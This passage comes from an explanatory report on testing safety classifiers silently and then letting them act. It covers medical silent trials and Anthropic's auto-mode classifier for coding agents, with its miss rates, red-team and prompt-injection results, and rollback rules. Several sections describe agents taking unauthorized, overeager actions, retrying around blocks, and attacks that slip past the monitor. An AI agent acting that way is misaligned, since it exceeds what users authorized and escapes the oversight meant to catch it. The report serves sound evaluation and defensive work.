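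Average speed is a poor guide to the delays people will notice. Uber wants at least 90% of the guardrail's answers to arrive within 100 milliseconds. In a load test on a single processor, the median was never above 26 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of answers took at least 77 milliseconds at five requests a second and 104 milliseconds at 50. A company with 50 requests a second that ran its component silently on a tenth of them would measure 77 milliseconds, and would see 104 only when the component began to check everything. Agents also do not wait for a silent classifier, so the company has to log how long they would have waited.

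The outage rate takes longer to measure than speed because outages are infrequent. By the rule of three, 30 days without an outage supports only the claim that outages happen less than once every ten days on average.

### Obtaining the true answers

In medicine, a silent trial can often measure recall as well as precision, because clinicians find out without extra work which patients deteriorated, including those the model didn't flag. For the action classifier, a silent run in which people review the flags will measure precision and the false positive rate, but it won't measure recall unless someone also audits unflagged actions.

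The answers can take time to arrive. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of AI systems in hospitals, gives a typical delay of 24 to 72 hours for a model that predicts transfers to intensive care, and 3 to 14 days for one that predicts sepsis. At the end of a 30-day silent trial of the sepsis model, the researchers might have complete answers for only the first 16 days. They should wait for the rest before calculating recall, because the cases that take longest to diagnose may also be the hardest to predict.

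People who supply the answers used for scoring also make mistakes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models and hospital staff extracted the same quality measures from patients' records. When they disagreed, the AI was right nearly half the time. Scoring the AI against the staff's answers would have counted each of those correct answers as an error.

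Comparing a new component with the old one has the same weakness. Pal and colleagues warn that when a policy in shadow mode disagrees with the policy in force, this does not show which one is wrong. At Uber, a stronger model evaluates each sampled interaction without access to the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then examine the cases where the two disagree, along with a sample where they agree. The agreements need checking because both models could have made the same mistake.

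Silent running also gives a clearer measure of the model's accuracy than later monitoring, because nobody has acted on the predictions. In an invented example, 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate in a month, and an alert flags 80 of them along with 220 who would not. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 27%. The hospital then shows the alerts to nurses, who prevent half of the 80 deteriorations. Of the 60 patients who still deteriorate, the alert had flagged 40, so measured recall falls to 67% and measured precision to 13%, even though the model has not changed and 40 patients are better off. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that hospitals can mistake this effect for a decline in the model's accuracy.

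### Fixing the promotion criteria in advance

The people who decide whether a component is ready to act are often the people who built it. If they see the data first, they can persuade themselves that a disappointing figure does not matter, or keep extending the silent run because they are afraid of complaints. Writing down the criteria in advance makes both harder. The company might choose these, with figures that suit its own traffic:

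| What to measure | Criterion for letting the classifier act |
|---|---|
| Actions that the classifier received, compared with the agents' own records | At least 99.9% |
| Time to answer in the busiest hour | 99% of answers within half a second |
| Actions that it received but failed to judge | No more than 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmless actions flagged | No more than 0.5%, with no unrepaired fault that causes false alarms every day |
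| Known dangerous actions sent through the live connection | All reach the log with a flag |
| Recall in tests outside deployment, on this exact version | At least 99% on the agreed kinds of danger |
| Cost | Within the agreed budget on the busiest day |

The table includes recall, which the silent run cannot measure, because otherwise a classifier that flagged almost nothing could pass on its low false positive rate and cost. Uber similarly requires every candidate policy to meet set thresholds on three separate collections of cases (clear-cut examples, attacks and samples of real traffic) before it enters shadow mode. An independent reviewer must also approve each activation.

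### A kidney model that flagged everyone

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial in Toronto that found a serious fault ordinary testing had missed. The team had developed a model to identify obstructed kidneys from an early ultrasound scan of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Many cases resolve without treatment, but some infants have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually follow infants with the condition using repeated ultrasound scans, and sometimes invasive tests that expose them to radiation.

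Between August and December 2020, clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children treated patients as usual while a separate team ran the model on the patients' scans, and the clinicians did not see its predictions. This protected the patients. It also kept the predictions from influencing the measurement, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery for it. A surgeon who had seen a prediction of obstruction might have been more likely to operate, which would have made the prediction look correct.

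The table shows how performance changed. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | Version of the model | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Development data, random 20% | Original | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial | Original | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
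| First silent trial | Age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent trial | Image format corrected, with age and side | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| First silent trial | Image format corrected, images only | 0.84 | 99% | 74% |
| Second silent trial | Retrained, with age and side | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |
| Second silent trial | Retrained, images only | 0.92 | 99% | 48% |

On live patients, the original model flagged every kidney. A hospital that monitored only missed cases would have seen perfect recall.

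The main cause of the model's poor performance in the silent trial was the file format. The development images were JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. Running both through the same cropping and adjustment steps did not remove the difference, but saving the new images as JPEGs and reading them back in raised the AUROC from about 0.5 to about 0.85. The researchers had first suspected that the patients had changed. Children in the silent trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model age and side hardly helped, and in the second silent trial, the model that used only images did as well as the one that also used age and side. The paper's abstract lists the shifts in age and side alongside the format as issues that the team corrected, but its results show that correcting the format accounted for nearly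 all of the improvement.

Testing on a random sample of the development data could not have revealed this fault, because all the images had the same format. An action classifier could fail in a similar way if the live system shortened long commands or arranged the user's messages differently from the test files.

The team had used patients from the first silent trial to find the repair, so they did not rely on the repaired score from that trial. They retrained the model on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial on later scans. The version that used age and side caught about 73 of 75 obstructed kidneys and wrongly flagged about 293 of 636 unobstructed ones, so roughly one flag in five was correct. The team had chosen the threshold to reach 90% recall, but actual recall was 97%. A higher threshold would probably have reduced false alarms and still met the target, although the team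 would have needed more new patients to confirm this.

The 75 scans of obstructed kidneys also came from only 28 children, and scans of the same child are not independent tests. Even 28 independent cases without a miss would support only the claim that recall is at least about 90%. The evidence for each type of patient is weaker still. Kwong and colleagues cite recall above 90% in every group as support for the model's safety, but the 100% recall for girls comes from six scans, a result compatible with a true recall of 54%, and the figure for children with hydronephrosis on both sides comes from a single obstructed kidney.

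Whether a patient had surgery is also an imperfect standard for checking the model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate varies with families' preferences, surgeons' judgment and changes in guidelines. The model could therefore score well by predicting what this hospital's surgeons tend to do, including any unnecessary operations.

The team also consulted families during the silent period. Of 44 people who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with their doctor or felt they did not know enough about AI. The answers helped the team decide what to explain to families, but they reflect attitudes toward a tool that nobody had yet used in treatment.

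### What silent trials usually measure, and the case for local testing

Most silent trials cover less than the one in Toronto. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. The great majority of the 75 reported AUROC, precision, recall or similar measures. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians found on the spot, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The review also found less discussion of how staff and patients had been involved or how people would interact with the tool.

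These gaps make the usual figures hard to interpret. The meaning of a 90% recall depends on whether doctors examined every patient or the researchers relied on billing codes. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials, and even the names and stated purposes of these trials varied. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, adds in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

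An international project, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is developing guidance to fill the gap. McCradden, who leads the project, and her colleagues argue that hospitals need evidence from their own wards before they use an AI tool, including evidence about its fairness to local groups of patients. She wants silent trials to become mandatory. She also co-authored the Toronto study and the 2026 review, so the three sources are not independent endorsements.

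The sepsis model provides separate evidence for local testing. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases that the model could score, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Precision also varied, from 13% to 26%. The new model was already issuing alerts during the study, but a silent trial could have found suitable thresholds before anyone received an alert.

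The hospitals ran the previous version silently in the background, which allowed a comparison with the new version on the same patients. The previous version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Shadow mode can therefore also help after a release, by showing whether an update is an improvement.

Local testing is slow for small hospitals, however. Researchers need about 370 sepsis cases to estimate a recall of 60% to within five percentage points. MetroHealth in Ohio, which recorded 1,850 cases in a little over a year, could collect 370 in about two and a half months. A hospital a tenth of its size would need about two years, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. Small hospitals would probably do better to pool their results on recall and use a short silent trial to check their own data connections, flag rates and thresholds.

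### An observer that never raised an alarm

Software teams can also fix their criteria in advance. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an unusually detailed attempt, though Wu, its sole author, also designed, owns and operates the system it studies. Anthropic's model Claude helped build the component and drafted the paper. No independent reviewer labeled the test cases, but the code and records are public.

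The system uses language models to write daily digests and analyses. Wu wanted to catch cases where the system had turned an error into plausible text. In one earlier incident, it received an error page instead of its source material and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis". The new component, which Wu calls an observer, first checks each text against five fixed rules, which cover signs such as error codes or repeated filler. If a rule flags a text, a language model examines it and must support any problem it reports with an exact quotation.

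Wu had records of 24 past incidents. In 16 of them, the failure left no text for the observer to read, for example because a program had stopped running. The observer could therefore cover at most a third of incidents like these 24.

In offline tests, the rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of four sound texts, but they caught none of four failures of new kinds. Wu had designed the rules around the six known failures, so catching them is weak evidence that the rules will catch future ones. The four misses may be more informative, despite the small number. By default, the language model receives only texts that a rule has flagged, so it could not have caught these four either.

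Wu also ran sabotage tests, which check whether a detector passes its tests for the right reason. For each of six known failures, the test program switched off the one rule that should catch it and ran the case again. All six then went undetected, as intended. If the observer had still flagged the text, something other than the rule would have been responsible, such as a fault that flagged everything. Wu had previously found that 67 checks in the same system had been running empty commands for months. The company could run a similar test by temporarily replacing its classifier in a test environment with one that approves everything. If the test report still showed no failures, it could not be used as evidence that the real classifier works.

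#### The silent period and the switch

The observer's first run on live data, on June 29, 2026, produced a systematic false alarm. One rule wrongly flagged star ratings as suspicious repetition because about ten sources shared them. Wu corrected the rule the same day. The observer then raised no flags during the official shadow period, which ran for 26 days, from June 30 to July 25.

Before examining the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for letting the observer affect quality scores and send alerts. It must have no unrepaired fault that had caused repeated false alarms. It must have either caught at least one real failure or raised no alarms at all. And it must cost almost nothing to run on days without alarms. The observer met all three conditions, but a program that did nothing would also have met them. Wu defends the second condition by arguing that a detector that raises no alarms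 adds no noise, that waiting indefinitely for a real failure would also be a bias, and that the decision can be reversed by changing one setting. This is reasonable when the observer adds to existing checks, but it would be dangerous if the company stopped asking users for approval because its classifier had raised no alarms.

While preparing the change, Wu tested the switch and found that it had no effect. The program that launched the observer never loaded the file containing the setting, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode regardless of the setting. The fault had not shown during the silent period because shadow mode was the default.

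Wu connected the switch, but the scores in enforcing mode were still identical to those in shadow mode. The observer added its findings to the list of problems only after the system had prepared the instructions for scoring the day's work. The reports nevertheless stated that the findings affected the scores. An audit of the code found the fault on the first day. A sabotage test of the rules could not have found it, because the rules were working and the fault was in a later step. A test would have had to send a known failure through the whole system and check that the final score changed.

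#### Why twelve quiet days have no precision

The enforcing period supplied 12 usable days, and the observer flagged nothing. It therefore had no correct flags out of no flags at all:

precision = 0 ÷ 0

The observer flagged nothing, so its precision was undefined, and the data fit 0% as well as 100%. Wu had promised in advance to report such a result as undefined, and did so. Recall was also undefined, because nobody found a failure of the relevant kind during the days the observer ran silently.

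The 12 days without an alert support some operational claims. The observer did not produce too many alerts, and it used no language-model calls. If the days were independent and conditions stayed the same, they would also support a claim that the observer raises alerts on fewer than about 22% of days.

Later events showed that a period without flags can be misleading. By October 5, the observer had run for another 56 days in enforcing mode without a flag. But on August 18, Wu had noticed two false labels in a nightly report, one of which presented social media material as established industry practice. None of the five rules could detect them, so Wu added a sixth. In late September, an audit found that the observer had been reading only the last text each day from sources that produced several. Comparing the number of texts it read each day with the number the system produced could have revealed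 this from the start.

Commitments about how to analyze a period work best when they are made before it begins. Wu writes in the abstract that the rules for analyzing the enforcing period were frozen before it opened, but the paper dates them to July 31, five days after enforcing mode began. The delay probably made no difference because there were no flags to interpret, but in a week with flags, early results could have influenced the rules.

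### What silent running leaves unknown

Running a component silently does not test how people will respond to it. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, note that a silent run can test speed, compatibility with local data and likely faults, but that measuring effects on pathologists' workload and decisions requires a study in which they see the output. They describe one in which three pathologists examined 167 slides for signs that breast cancer had spread. With AI assistance, the time per slide fell from 129 seconds to 58, and the pathologists' average recall rose from 81% to 93%, although the difference in recall was not statistically significant. A silent run could have measured the AI's own recall, but not whether the pathologists would ignore its correct findings or accept its mistakes.

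If the company's classifier flags 4,000 actions a day among 200 developers, the company can predict from shadow mode that each developer will face about 20 interruptions a day. It can't tell whether developers will read the twentieth message as carefully as the first, or whether they will split a blocked command into smaller ones that pass. Shadow mode, like replay, also can't show what agents would try after a block.

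A silent run cannot show whether the component reduces harm, because the component's output has no effect on live operation. Even a model that predicts sepsis perfectly will not help patients if its alerts arrive after doctors have started treatment. Finding out whether the component reduces harm requires comparing outcomes with and without it in use, preferably in a randomized trial.

Attackers are also likely to behave differently while a classifier is silent, because it doesn't affect whether their attempts succeed. They have no reason to disguise their requests from it, and it gives them no refusals to learn from. For instance, Anthropic measured a low flag rate during its month in shadow mode on traffic from people who could not yet tell that the new classifier was there.

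## Letting the component act on a limited scale

Once the classifier has run silently without serious faults, the company can let it block actions for a few developers. It first has to decide whether those developers will keep approving actions themselves. If they do, a person still has to approve any dangerous action the classifier misses. If the classifier replaces their approvals, every dangerous action it misses goes ahead. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic chose to have the classifier replace the user's approvals.

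### How people and agents respond

People find ways around a check that interrupts them. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Once the classifier starts blocking actions, the company should track how much of its agents' work still goes through it.

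Agents respond to blocks too. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and is told to look for a safer route, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, an agent that kept trying would have a 43% chance of getting one through before reaching the limit of three. Attempts at the same goal usually resemble each other, which lowers that chance, but an agent can also learn from the reasons it receives, which could raise it.

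Human reviewers get tired. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because nearly all the commands are harmless. With 20 dangerous actions in a million, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99.99% of them. The same users' rejection of 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work is more informative, because it shows that they do object to some decisions.

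Once the component can act, its false positives block harmless actions. At a rate of 0.4%, each of the company's developers now has about 20 blocked a day. How much a block disrupts work depends on what happens next. If it ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish, but in auto mode the agent usually finds another way and the user may not notice. If false positives were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in 15 million, so a session that reaches the limit probably has a systematic problem. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for these settings, gives the usual cause as missing information about the user's own systems.

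A false-positive rate per action also understates how many sessions are affected. At 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. False positives alone could explain why the payroll company Gusto found a block in about 10% of its sessions, a figure Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks.

Finally, people give agents more to do when they no longer have to approve each step. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that difference may be due to who chose to adopt it. If the company's agents took 25% more actions and the share that was dangerous stayed the same, the classifier would face 25 dangerous actions a day instead of 20.

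### First users, size, stopping rules and rollback

The first users should be people whose work the company can restore if something goes wrong, so they need good backups and no access to live customer data. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it still recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Volunteers are convenient first users because they report problems, but they are probably more patient than their colleagues. The second group should include developers who did not volunteer and teams with unusual tools.

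Suppose the company starts with 10 of its 200 developers, for 20 working days. Their agents take about 50,000 actions a day. About one of these will be dangerous, and the classifier will wrongly block about 200 others. The company will learn a lot about false blocks within a week, but little about recall even by the end, because only about 20 dangerous actions will occur and somebody would have to notice the misses. Starting with few developers does limit the damage. With a recall of 80%, the classifier would let through about four dangerous actions, compared with 80 if all 200 developers had started at once.

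Ten developers are also too few to find problems that affect only some developers. If none of the 10 has a serious problem, the company can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of similar developers would have one. With 50 developers, the figure is 6%.

The company should write its stopping rules before the release and name someone who can apply them without asking permission. They might look like this:

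| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An action that the classifier allowed causes serious damage | Return everyone to the previous safeguard and investigate |
| More than 260 false blocks in a day | Add no more developers until someone finds the cause |
| More than 5% of sessions run with neither the classifier nor approvals | Add no more developers, and ask people why they switched it off |
| The classifier fails to judge more than 1 in 10,000 actions | Return to the previous safeguard until it is reliable |

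The limit of 260 allows for random variation. With an average of 200 false blocks a day, the standard deviation is about 14 if the blocks are independent. The count would exceed a limit of 228, two standard deviations above the average, by chance on about one day in 40, giving a 40% chance of at least one needless pause in 20 days. Real counts vary more because an agent often repeats similar actions, so the company should check the limit against the daily counts from shadow mode.

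A rollback has to apply to work already in progress. Claude Code's users can leave auto mode at any time, administrators can turn it off for their organization, and Anthropic can turn it off from its own servers. But in versions before 2.1.251, a running session kept auto mode until the session ended, even after an administrator had turned it off, so an agent on an overnight task could have continued in auto mode until morning.

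The company also needs to know which settings a rollback would restore. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and those rules apply again when it stops. For the 48% of users who had written such rules, turning off the classifier would therefore mean that most commands run unchecked again. A rollback also can't undo damage already done. Because any classifier will miss something, Anthropic puts most of its engineering effort in this area into containment, which limits what an agent can reach whether or not anyone approves its actions.

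### From research preview to default setting

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview. Team plan customers received it first, with Enterprise and API customers due to follow within days, and customers had to switch it on themselves. Individual Pro subscribers could use it from the week of May 18, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). At a conference that summer, two Anthropic employees said that almost everyone at the company used auto mode.

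When auto mode became the default on other plans on August 14, Enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to evaluate it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. By November it was the starting mode in current versions of Claude Code on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations with Anthropic's configuration for health data.

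Moving a component from opt-in to default changes who uses it as well as how many people do. People who switched on auto mode in the spring had chosen it, and many had probably read its warnings. Making it the default added people who had made no such choice, so the evidence from the spring comes from a different group of users.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code first applies the user's rules and a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything. It then allows edits inside the project folder, which users can usually reverse with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, edits elsewhere on the computer and tasks the agent hands to other agents. The order is the same in the November documentation, except that edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even inside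 the project.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It also withholds the text of files and web pages the agent has read, because these may contain hostile instructions. Without this information, if an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

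The classifier's slower second stage reviews only what the fast first stage has flagged, so it can reduce false positives but not false negatives. In March, Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for both stages together. The intervals in the last row assume that the cases are independent.

| | False positives, 10,000 internal actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
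|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| 95% interval, both stages | 0.3% to 0.5% | 8% to 30% | 4% to 7% |

The second stage let through about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager actions it had flagged, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. At the company, the first stage alone would block 85,000 harmless actions a day, or 425 for each developer. Nobody would keep that switched on, so the company has to accept the extra misses to have a classifier that people will use.

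The three columns describe different populations. The 10,000 actions came from the ordinary work of Anthropic's employees, so they are a good sample for estimating the false positive rate at Anthropic. The rate may be higher at companies whose systems the classifier has less information about. The 1,000 leaks are synthetic and cover one kind of harm.

The 52 overeager actions were real, but they were not a random sample of dangerous actions. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier should receive, which could make the 17% miss rate too optimistic. With only 52 actions, nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 8% to 30%.

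In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger in its reasoning but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

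### Testing 1,053 people with a dangerous command

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

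| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed, so using both would have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

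The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake. The setting may also have made the classifier's task easier, because a dangerous command inserted by the vendor has no connection with the user's request, while real overeager actions look like reasonable steps toward it. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on which ones they were.

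Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue cannot fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved more than four out of five even early in a session.

### Comparing flagged sessions

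Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from customers who had agreed to this. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

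These are shares of flagged sessions, so the flagging alone can create a difference between the modes. Suppose customers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all of these. Suppose the systems also flagged many harmless sessions, for a total of 1,000 flagged sessions with manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, because auto mode sessions ran longer and contained more that could trigger a flag. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although harm was equally common in both modes. Flagging could just as easily hide a larger advantage for auto mode. The share of all sessions in each mode that were harmful would help settle this, but Anthropic has not published it.

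Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and if they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage. The comparison is useful because it concerns real work, and the gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested. But it cannot show how much of the gap the classifier caused.

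### Outside testers and deliberate attacks

For two weeks, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Across the shared and withheld attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

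The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make the improvement, so the held-out results are better evidence. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the old version's miss rate on the held-out set was also 12%, the new rate would be:

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%

The improvement therefore seems to extend to attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic does not give the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate an uncertainty interval. It also does not report whether the new version blocks more harmless actions. This second omission matters because, as Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) explains, a monitor that blocks risky changes as soon as the agent writes them will stop a lot of harmless work, while one that waits until the agent runs or publishes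 them has fewer chances to act. Apollo expects to repeat such tests when developers release new versions of their monitors.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent that reads it. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. If all 720 were independent, this would support a success rate below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the limit would be about 4%.

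The result also provides little evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. If that average covers the same three models, that is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from 2 to 0 could easily be chance. The same scenarios were more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automatic reviewer reduced the success rate from 19% to 5.8%.

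Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were not adapted to the systems in the test, whereas real attackers can adapt theirs. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 27, 2026) describes an attack on auto mode that, according to the security researcher Johann Rehberger, worked in most of his trials.

### An independent test with 81% misses

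The least favorable result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode within two weeks of its launch. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which items it covered, how many the action might affect or how risky the action was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged whether the user had authorized each one.

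Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the overall counts. Combining them with the rates in the paper gives the full breakdown:

| | Unauthorized | Authorized | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reached the classifier and blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Reached the classifier and allowed | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Never reached the classifier | 51 | 42 | 93 |
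| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorized actions, or 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). Of all actions, authorized or not, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have missed 51 of the 142 unauthorized actions, or 36%. Agents often made such edits when the command they would normally have used was unavailable. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it received, or 70%, and blocked 22 of the 69 authorized ones, a false positive rate of 32%.

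The classifier did respond to signs of danger. Its miss rate was 94% for the requests that affected the fewest items and 78% for those that affected the most, and its false positive rate rose from 9% to 35% when the environment was riskier. This suggests that it was better at recognizing large or risky operations than at recognizing whether the user had agreed to them, which fits Anthropic's account of its misses.

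### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's 17% covers the decisions of the classifier's two stages, while the 81% also includes actions that never reached the classifier, so the 17% is better compared with the 70%.

The rest probably comes mostly from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests with unclear limits, which is where the classifier is weakest. Somebody had noticed and objected to each of Anthropic's 52 cases, and some were probably more obvious. The paper's abstract describes the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but only the false positive rate came from a sample of traffic. Neither miss rate is an estimate for all dangerous actions in ordinary use.

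A company could combine the two figures if it knew how common each kind of case was. If one in ten of its dangerous actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be about 23%. If half did, the rate would be 49%. Nobody has published an estimate of that share.

The stress test's 142 unauthorized actions came from only four types of task, so they provide less evidence than 142 unrelated cases would. A Claude model judged which actions the user had authorized, and people checked its answers. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, for instance by showing it whether a command would discard unsaved work. Measuring how much these changes have helped with ambiguous requests would require a new test. Most edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier.

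In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tasks ended in harm instead of how often a classifier missed something. Of 682 tasks with a built-in danger, 19.7% ended in harm without an approval step and 14.8% with auto mode, while the share completed safely fell from 57% to 44%. Of 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, 71.6% ended in harm without an approval step and 62.7% with auto mode, a difference of nine tasks that could be chance.

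These figures do not come from a direct test of the product, because the researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own and ran the agent without approvals in different software. A cleaner comparison in the same paper kept Claude Code and both models the same and changed only the method of approval. The alternative method first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the approving model what happened. It reduced harmful outcomes on the hidden dangers from 62.7% to 6.9%, which suggests that the main weakness there was judging commands by reading them.

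### What the classifier should be compared with

A 17% miss rate may be an improvement or a step backwards, depending on what the classifier replaces. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a regression for those who carefully reviewed every action. By August it was comparing auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts". That comparison is reasonable for a default setting, which applies to average users, but it does not show whether auto mode is an improvement for careful ones.

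The company can estimate what share of dangerous actions it already stops. If a quarter of its sessions run with no check, and its developers review the rest as well as the 1,053 testers did, that share is about 10% (0.75 × 13.6%). A classifier that stops 83% would be far better, and would still be better if the true figure were 50%. But if one team reads every command that touches the customer database and catches 95% of the dangerous ones, the classifier would miss more than three times as many as that team does (17% compared with 5%).

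Both teams can work in the same company, and auto mode allows for this by letting administrators require a person's approval for chosen commands while the classifier handles everything else. The benefit depends on whether the team is as careful as it believes, and none of these studies measured careful reviewers. The company could test this with the vendor's method, occasionally showing its own reviewers the text of a dangerous command while making sure that nothing runs if they approve it.

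## Estimating what the component misses while it is in use

The recall estimated in tests before release may no longer hold once the classifier is checking every developer's agents, because the agents, their work and any attackers keep changing. The company can update the estimate with four methods, each of which depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

| Method | What the company does | What it has to assume |
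|---|---|---|
| Audit | Reviews a sample of unflagged actions | Reviewers recognize a dangerous action when they see one |
| Seeded test cases | Places artificial dangerous actions among the real ones | The artificial actions are as hard to catch as real ones |
| Capture-recapture | Compares what two detectors caught | The two detectors' misses are unrelated |
| Periodic testing | Checks regularly that the classifier still works | The check would reveal most of the faults that occur |

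### Auditing unflagged actions

With a recall of 80%, the classifier misses 4 of the 20 dangerous actions each day. The 4 misses are among about 996,000 unflagged actions. Reviewers who pick unflagged actions at random over several weeks need about 750,000 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, which would take 12,500 hours at a minute per review.

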